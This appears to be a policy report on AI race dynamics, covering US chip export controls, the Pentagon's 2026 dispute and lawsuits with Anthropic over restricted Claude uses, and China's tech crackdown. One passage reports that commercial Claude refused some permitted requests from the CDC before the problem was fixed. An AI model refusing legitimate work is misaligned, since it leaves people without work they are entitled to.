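Before November 2026, the export controls made work harder for Chinese developers but did not keep them from the frontier. DeepSeek built R1 with chips that Nvidia says it delivered before the ban, and other developers rented chips abroad.

Some restricted chips may also have reached China directly. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors that November, worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Freedom Bunker. If both accounts are right, someone other than Nvidia supplied the processors. Huang has maintained that there was no evidence that chips were diverted to China.

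The November rule seems to have had a larger effect. Zhipu had been expected to release GLM-5.5 that month but was behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until at least early 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, and the rule was only a week old when Reuters reported Zhipu's delay, so the rule cannot have caused all of that delay.

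American labs were trying to block distillation of their models at about the same time, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two measures to affect different stages of model development. A developer uses a stronger model's outputs mainly to refine a model it has already trained, so blocking distillation slows minor updates first. Training a new flagship model takes far more computing power, so Chan expects limits on renting it to do the most harm at that stage.

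The restrictions do not affect all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. The founder of a Chinese education company says the restrictions hardly affect firms that build applications, because few of them train their own models. In AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, however, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of the restrictions and the anti-distillation measures a short-term "total lockdown".

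Part of Nvidia's warning is also coming true. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is using its own chips to train its next Qwen models. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Selling more Nvidia chips would probably not have prevented this shift, since Beijing has subsidised domestic chips since 2014, but the new rule gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy them. Whether slowing China's AI development now justifies encouraging its shift to domestic chips depends largely on when AI becomes decisive. A year's delay matters much more to someone who expects AGI within a few years than to someone like Krishnan, who does not.

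A delayed Chinese model counts as restraint, but it does not slow the American labs. The model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that it may not make them more careful either. In the earlier example, the leading American lab's safety level was 0.33, set by a close domestic rival, while the Chinese rival would have allowed 0.44. If export controls widen the lead over China from 0.4 to 0.5, the Chinese limit rises to

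0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56,

and the leader stays at 0.33. The controls reduce the pressure on American labs only if China is the rival that constrains them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in an essay that with a healthy lead, the United States could give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. Aschenbrenner also acquired a financial stake in the issue soon after publishing his essay, when he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

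### How the companies divided

| Company or group | Position on tighter chip controls | What they would do to its business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Cost it Chinese sales |
| AMD | Against the limits in the 2026 defence bill | Cost it Chinese sales |
| Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others | Against | Restrict members that rent out computing abroad |
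| Anthropic | In favour | Weaken its Chinese competitors |
| Elon Musk, whose SpaceX includes xAI | In favour, in November 2026 | Weaken xAI's Chinese competitors |

These positions closely follow the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia's position shows that it put its sales first. Amodei may well believe his security argument for chip controls, but his support for them cannot show whether he does, because they also handicap firms that undercut Anthropic's prices. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", but a trade group that represents Meta resisted one of the main ways to do so.

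The government had a real geopolitical motive in 2022, when it blocked sales that an American company wanted to make. In 2025 it gave way over the H20 and H200. Rendall and colleagues infer that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Another reading, that Trump's officials were racing for market share, does not explain why the president approved action against diversion three times and his own commerce secretary held it up. Officials who feared China finally prevailed in November 2026, helped by an existing draft and a scandal that made Nvidia difficult to defend.

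The administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose which Chinese AI models they use. Airbnb and Coinbase use such models, which are often cheaper and easier to customise than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule is meant to discourage their use without banning it. If it works, companies will pay more for AI and the American labs will face less competition, so this time the government's security policy would also raise the labs' profits.

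## US defence contracts with AI labs and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government can also put pressure on an AI lab as a customer, by insisting on its own terms and taking the work to a competitor if the lab objects. For years the labs' own rules barred much military work, but by mid-2025 four of them had agreements with the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

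### From Project Maven to the Pentagon agreements

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

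OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had asked Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use when he sold the company, co-wrote the explanation, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI and the need for democracies to lead. Besides this geopolitical reason, Google had a commercial one, because it sells cloud services to the government.

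American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The next month it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged civilian agencies $1 for their models under deals with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government.

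### What a contract is worth

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic has a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly, Anthropic would receive $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The contract mattered somewhat more when the dispute came to a head. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, 144 per cent more than in the first, so first-quarter revenue was about

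11.6 / 2.44 ≈ $4.8 billion.

The Pentagon's $25 million would have been about half a per cent of that. A lab that sells licences for a dollar and accepts such a small contract presumably wants something besides the money.

One such benefit is access to classified work, which takes time to earn. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A lab with a clearance can compete for contracts that newer companies cannot, and it learns what intelligence and military users need.

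Government approval also reassures other buyers. Defence contractors build Claude into their own products, and a cautious bank may trust a model more if the military does. After the government withdrew its approval, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about dealing with it.

The role of political favour is harder to document. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported President Trump and had supported AI regulation. He was an interested party, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also used political language when he announced that he would replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service".

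Contracts also make the Pentagon and AI labs depend on each other. Hegseth called Claude too risky for the military, but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Anthropic has much less control over the Pentagon's version, where the monitoring software only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy is only a contractual promise, because the company can neither see how the military uses Claude nor technically prevent a forbidden use.

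By January 2026, this policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address",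 so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough.

Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry on 9 January by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national security needs.

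Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies blocked Claude the same day. Neither man mentioned China in his announcement, and both complained that a company was trying to dictate to the military.

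### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto has some merit. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on the company's answer.

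Michael also worried about limits trained into the model. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and a buyer cannot find every refusal by inspecting it. Refusals had already caused trouble in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

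His more alarming claims did not hold up in the lawsuit. In March he said that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But the company has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivery. Testing might miss such tampering, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which would include the models it was buying instead.

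An objection to Anthropic's terms would also have justified only buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage, either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because Hegseth had used two procurement laws to make parallel designations.

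| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and the bans of 27 February | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Protects Anthropic's civilian government work and its ordinary business with military contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work |

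In the California case, Judge Rita Lin's March order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). In August, she ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had given it no chance to respond before acting.

The government's own documents were her main evidence. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. His four-page memorandum was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision it was supposed to justify. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, did it instead. The law also required officials to consider milder measures, and the record contained no sign that they had.

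Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to make military contractors boycott Anthropic in work unrelated to defence. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential to the Pentagon from the start. In April, while the military was fighting, it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the Pentagon's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas, both Trump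 appointees, formed the majority in September.

Differences between the two laws partly explain the rulings. The law in Lin's court defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the D.C. Circuit also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The judges thought it enough that the company builds restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work the Pentagon considers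 authorised.

The different wording cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, while Lin had found retaliation and an unfair procedure in much the same events. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

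Henderson's distinction between open limits and secret sabotage matters for safety because developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests. If building in a refusal counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any lab whose model declines a task the Pentagon wants done. The majority would presumably answer that the Pentagon must still have reasonable grounds to fear for its own systems. But a lab can do little to contest those grounds if judges defer to the military on what is reasonable, and a lab that wants defence work may decide to train fewer refusals into its models.

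On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon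 can keep Claude out of defence work, but the rest of the government can use it.

### What rivals did, and what it cost Anthropic

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater", though he had just lost business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat. Hegseth had already signalled that Anthropic was replaceable when he mentioned his other vendors. The Pentagon thus created race pressure by giving Anthropic reason to fear losing business to a domestic rival.

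A group of employees from Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company. Four technology trade associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported Anthropic, telling the court that their members feared similar treatment.

The lawsuit produced little evidence of large losses. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

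It is unclear how much of this happened. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration was obeying Lin's first order in April and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. Anthropic's total revenue rose by about three and a half times between the first and third quarters. Lin's first order had suspended most of the bans since the spring, so that growth does not prove they were harmless. She gave a similar answer in August when the government cited the rise in Anthropic's valuation.

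Officials also continued to want Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and gave government agencies access to it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

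### Whether a lab can refuse the state

One reading of the dispute is that the state can punish a lab for holding back. Federal agencies obeyed Trump's post within hours, before the Pentagon had written down its reasons. Customers outside defence became alarmed, and a competitor got the work Anthropic had declined. Almost nine months later, one of the two designations is still in force, and a court has approved the reasoning behind it.

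The dispute can also be read as showing that a lab with large private revenue can refuse the state. Anthropic never accepted the two uses. Losing Pentagon business directly cost it at most a tiny part of its income. It kept growing quickly and sold shares to the public in November, while the dispute was still in court. Its founders hold enough votes to stop shareholders from forcing a settlement. It could also sue before a judge who was willing to rule against the president, which a Chinese company resisting an order from Beijing could not do.

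Each reading is right about a different threat. Losing the Pentagon's contract mattered little to Anthropic because its private revenue protected it, but Hegseth's wider ban targeted that revenue. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the military and one of their largest customers. Anthropic could not have used its revenue to replace their data centres quickly, so Lin's order, rather than the company's size, protected it from this threat.

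The refusal also differed from the restraint that safety advocates usually seek. Anthropic limited what one customer could do with Claude without slowing its own research, and it released Mythos within six weeks of Trump's ban. The Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on use rather than faster training. Defence contracts of this size therefore seem to influence which safeguards labs keep more than how quickly they build.

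A smaller lab with the same objections would be in a weaker position because it might need the Pentagon's money and might not survive if worried customers left during the weeks it waited for a court ruling. OpenAI took Anthropic's place less than a day after the ban, and Anthropic obtained its first court order after 27 days.

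## China's crackdown on technology platforms, 2020 to 2022

The Chinese technology companies that Beijing punished from late 2020 accepted their penalties, whereas Anthropic sued the American government. In less than two years, Chinese officials halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, fined Alibaba a record sum, forced the ride-hailing company Didi to delist from the New York Stock Exchange and outlawed for-profit school tutoring. The campaign is strong evidence that Beijing can stop a company quickly, but much weaker evidence that it would use this power to slow AI.

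### From Ant to the tutoring ban

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment service Alipay and arranges small loans. Banks supplied almost 98 per cent of the money for these loans, so Ant bore little of the risk that borrowers would default. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. On 2 November four financial regulators summoned Ma and published a draft rule that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they shared with a bank. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's upcoming public share offering (Angela Huyue Zhang, *Agility Over Stability*, 2022).

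The draft rule threatened Ant's business even without the halt. For every 100 yuan of loans, Ant had put up about 2 yuan and would now need 30, so the same capital could support only

2 / 30 ≈ 7 per cent

of its previous lending. Investors had valued Ant as a technology company, and shares in such companies sold for about four times as much, relative to profits, as shares in banks. The regulators therefore had a respectable reason to stop the sale, since buyers would have paid a technology company's price for something that was about to look more like a bank.

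On 24 December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces antitrust law, raided Alibaba, according to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine*. It was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its shopping sites and those of its competitors. On 10 April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), equal to 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China, as Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021) reports. Officials then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar conduct. Later that year the regulator fined the food-delivery company Meituan, bringing the total for the two companies to $3.3 billion.

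Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021 (Pan and Feng, 2022, *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion, ends year-long probe*). Sources told Reuters (2022) that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had urged Didi to wait for a review of its data practices. Two days after the listing, the regulator announced a cybersecurity investigation, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year. In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each.

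The tutoring industry suffered most. On 24 July 2021, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy to reduce homework and tutoring, according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*. Companies that taught school subjects for profit had to become non-profits or close. They could no longer teach at weekends or in school holidays, or sell shares to the public, according to UCLA's summary of the rules. One company spent nearly 20 billion yuan on closing costs, including severance pay and cancelled leases, which was more than Alibaba's fine. At the end of August, regulators limited under-18s to one hour of online games a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

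By March 2022 China's technology giants had lost $2 trillion in market value since their peak in early 2021, according to Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024). The fines on Alibaba, Meituan and Didi add up to about $4.5 billion, or roughly 0.2 per cent of that loss. Investors were evidently more worried about what regulators might do next than about the fines. Some of the fall had other causes, including American threats to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges.

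### How officials moved so fast

Chinese regulators could demand much more than the law allowed. Along with its fine, Alibaba received "administrative guidance" containing 16 requests on subjects ranging from data protection to consumer disputes. The guidance had no legal force, but Alibaba was unlikely to ignore it just after paying a record fine. In January 2021 the central bank published draft guidelines that mentioned breaking up payment companies, although the antitrust law gave no basis for a break-up and the central bank was not responsible for enforcing that law.

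Regulators also faced little risk of having to defend their decisions in court. In the Didi case, the Cyberspace Administration listed 16 violations, including the unlawful collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones, according to its official statement, translated in Webster (2022), *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. But it kept secret its most serious findings, which concerned national security. It also cited two laws that took effect after the investigation began, arguing that Didi had continued to break them. A company with access to an independent court would probably have contested both the secrecy and the use of the newer laws.

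Once Party leaders had signalled their wishes, the agencies had reason to compete in carrying them out. On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, made stronger antitrust enforcement and "preventing the excessive expansion of capital" priorities. Such signals leave much to interpretation, and another official meeting called for giving equal importance to development and regulation, according to a translation by Pekingnology. But Chinese officials' careers depend on their superiors' opinion of them, so after the Politburo's statement it was safer to do too much than too little. Agencies could also gain staff and influence. The antitrust bureau rose in rank in 2021 and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years.

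Companies could lobby in private, but opposing the government publicly was dangerous. After Ma's speech, a newspaper affiliated with the central bank published three commentaries attacking his arguments, and he stayed out of public view until January. Alibaba thanked the regulator that fined it. The company had 60 days to appeal but accepted the fine at once, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021).

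Antitrust cases against large American platforms took years.

| Case | Opened | Main ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's exclusive dealing, China | December 2020 | Fine, April 2021 | 3½ months |
| Google's shopping results, European Union | November 2010 | Fine of €2.4 billion, June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
| Google's search monopoly, United States | October 2020 | Judge rules against Google, August 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
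| Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, United States | December 2020 | Judge rules for the company, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |

Google also appealed against the European fine, and the EU's highest court did not uphold it until September 2024. The table makes China look faster than it was because it covers only the time after each case opened, when Chinese regulators moved very fast. They were slow to start, since Alibaba's competitor JD.com had complained about the same practice in 2015, more than five years before the fine. In Europe, the shopping-comparison site Foundem complained in 2009, about seven and a half years before the Commission fined Google.

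Investors treated the Chinese cases as more serious than American and European actions against internet platforms, which could take years of hearings to change anything at a company like Google. City University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Big Tech in China* reports that Alibaba's share price fell significantly when the investigation began, while its rivals' prices rose. The same analysis found only minor effects from the American and European actions.

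### Why regulation swings between extremes

Zhang thinks the same features of the Chinese system produced both the long delay before the crackdown and its sudden severity. As long as the leaders want growth from an industry, regulators avoid actions that might harm it. Companies exploit this by lobbying and by designing products that fall between agencies' jurisdictions, as Ant did when it presented itself as a technology company although financial services brought in almost 90 per cent of its revenue. Censorship suppresses public complaints, and officials are reluctant to report problems upward, so the leaders learn of a problem only once it threatens social or financial stability. They then mobilise the whole bureaucracy, and with no strong courts to check them, the agencies go too far.

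Excessive enforcement frightens investors and slows the economy, so China's leaders relax the rules and the problems can build up again. Zhang sees the same pattern in the early months of Covid-19, when local officials in Wuhan suppressed doctors' warnings before the central government imposed drastic lockdowns. In the United States, judges slow such swings. In June 2021, a judge dismissed the first federal and state complaints against Facebook, despite strong public pressure to regulate the company.

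Her account explains the overreaction better than the delay. The leaders set up a committee under Vice Premier Liu He in 2017 to stop new financial products from escaping oversight through gaps between regulators, and the central bank was drafting tighter rules for companies like Ant by 2018, so at least some senior officials very likely knew about the risks. The leaders may have preferred growth, since the government's work report of May 2020 still promised "accommodative and prudential regulation" of platforms. The theory is also difficult to test because it does little to predict when a swing will come.

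### Competing explanations

Ant is the best evidence that concern about financial risk motivated the crackdown. China's central bank may have to rescue banks that make bad loans, and Ant was arranging loans on a huge scale while the banks carried nearly all the risk. The central bank had issued a series of new rules in the summer of 2020, before Ma spoke. His speech seems to have been a last attempt to stop regulation that was already coming, although it probably made the response harsher.

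Concern about monopoly explains the fine on Alibaba, which did force merchants into exclusive arrangements. But if officials mainly wanted more competition, they left much undone. The antitrust bureau fined many companies for failing to report past mergers, but each fine was at most 500,000 yuan, and the bureau did not undo those deals in its first wave of enforcement. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang says the crackdown seems to have entrenched the dominant companies.

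The official reason for punishing Didi was data security, and the company did hold sensitive data on millions of journeys. Its disobedience seems to have mattered at least as much. The regulator acted two days after Didi went ahead with its listing, and later accused it of "feigning compliance". Outsiders cannot judge how dangerous Didi's data practices were because the national security findings are secret.

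Supporters of the campaign cite inequality, which the leadership promised to reduce under the slogan "common prosperity". That goal fits the tutoring ban and the pressure on delivery companies to treat their workers better. But Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, whose argument Zhang describes, reply that inequality and the gaps in regulation had existed for years. They think the timing had more to do with the Party congress due in 2022, because a sudden campaign let officials "demonstrate their loyalty and competence".

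Other critics see the crackdown as an attempt to bring powerful founders under political control. Ma's treatment supports this view, as do the small stakes the state has since acquired in subsidiaries of the technology giants. These "golden shares" give the state influence over content and other business decisions. Such accounts can become stories of feuds among senior leaders, and The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* comments on their "almost conspiratorial tone".

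No single motive explains all the targets. The central bank, the antitrust bureau and the internet regulator each had aims that predated the campaign, and the leadership's approval allowed them all to act at once. Political control therefore explains the timing of the measures better than their content.

### What the campaign cost

Two studies estimate the economic damage with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares changes in places or industries that a policy hit hard with changes in those it affected less. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the policy's effect.

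Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, compared cities with different numbers of school-age children. A city with 10,000 more children, or about 2 per cent more, lost about 50 more education job postings a month. From this they calculated that the ban eliminated more than 3 million job openings in four months and cost at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. Arts and sports training, which the government had encouraged, also shrank, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business. The national totals are less certain than the differences between cities, because the ban left no unaffected city for comparison. The job figures count vacancies, so they do not show how many people lost their jobs.

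The ban may not have reduced tutoring. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed households and found that tutoring enrolment and spending rose. Low-income families suffered most, and their children's results got worse. The two studies could both be right if families replaced companies with private tutors, who are harder to regulate and may charge more. The government was able to close the industry within months, but it did not remove the competition for school places that had created the demand.

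The effect on start-ups also ran against the campaign's stated purpose. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues studied 168 industries from 2020 to 2022, 41 of which had close ties to the big platforms. After new antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect in February 2021, the number of monthly investments in those 41 industries fell by 22.66 per cent relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37 per cent.

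Rong and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty, which made investors especially wary of very young companies. The guidelines may not have caused all of it, since the Didi investigation and other measures followed within months and probably discouraged some of the same investors. The big platforms had also been important investors in start-ups. Either way, founders had fewer private backers just as foreign venture capital was leaving China.

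### The retreat

Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, dates the end of the crackdown to the spring of 2022. On 16 March, with technology shares close to their lowest point, Liu He's committee, which had earlier cleared the way for action against Ant, promised policies to support the markets and an early end to the "rectification" of the platforms. The authorities still took years to close individual cases. Alibaba remained under supervision until August 2024, when the antitrust regulator announced that the company's three-year rectification was complete, according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*.

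By 2025 officials were courting the companies they had punished. The South China Morning Post reports that Premier Li Qiang pledged more support for platforms and that a vice-premier called on them to lead in innovation and stabilise employment. Ma attended Xi's meeting with executives that February, and a law to promote the private economy took effect in May. The government needed jobs and consumer spending during a trade war with the United States, so this reversal fits Zhang's view that the leaders adapt to whichever problem seems most urgent.

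Regulation has since tightened again in a different form. Under the campaign against involution, officials have issued a list of 49 practices forbidden to platforms, including price controls and the manipulation of platform rules. They have tested it first on hotels and restaurants, according to Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026). With a published list, companies at least know in advance what they may not do, which Ant and the tutoring companies did not.

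### What it implies for AI

The Chinese government removed Didi's app from every store within days and could probably do the same to a chatbot. It could probably also stop an AI company, because China's AI developers depend on official approval, domestic investors and data centres that officials can inspect, and they have no better access to independent courts than Didi had.

The crackdown does not show that the government would be willing to restrain AI development, because its targets were mostly consumer businesses such as shopping, lending, games and tutoring, and the state favoured chips and AI throughout. Zhang argues that the crackdown gave the government leverage to push technology companies towards advanced research and away from foreign stock markets, and so to reduce China's dependence on the West. It also steered private and state investors towards "hard tech" such as chips. This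 part of the campaign had a geopolitical motive and was meant to make China more competitive. It is unclear whether the crackdown sped up Chinese AI overall, since it also weakened Alibaba and Tencent, which later financed many of the country's model developers.

The tutoring ban is the best evidence that the expense of an AI slowdown might not deter Chinese leaders, who accepted heavy losses of jobs and tax revenue to pursue a social goal. But China did not risk falling behind another country by closing its tutoring companies. Pausing an AI developer could let American labs pull further ahead, and leaders who fear that would have a strong reason to let the work continue. The crackdown does not show how they would weigh a domestic danger against another country's lead.

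Beijing's approach to new technology also makes early restraint unlikely. The current Five-Year Plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", which Zhang explains in the DigiChina collection as letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly once concrete risks appear. She thinks China has been similarly tolerant of generative AI, and warned in the Strategist interview that a lax approach now could lead to a regulatory crisis. Waiting worked tolerably for Ant because the central bank could see the loans accumulating and stop the share sale before it happened, but it would work badly for an AI system whose first serious failure was irreversible.

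Officials would also need to know about a dangerous training run to stop it. Ant's offering, Didi's app and the tutoring companies' classes were all public, but a developer can train a model for months without announcing it. If Zhang is right that bad news is slow to reach the top of the Chinese government, its leaders might not hear about the run until it had finished.

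## Beijing's controls on AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Chinese officials have delayed chatbot releases, restricted AI researchers' travel and forced Meta to give up a company it had already bought. They had earlier used similar powers against Ant and Alibaba, but most of the newer controls govern what AI products can show the public, who can own AI companies and which technology can leave the country. Only one of them clearly delayed leading models, and its main purpose was to control content.

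### The generative AI rules of 2023

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material). The draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this standard effectively impossible. Language models learn from many web pages that contradict one another, and no developer can guarantee that everything a model produces is true.

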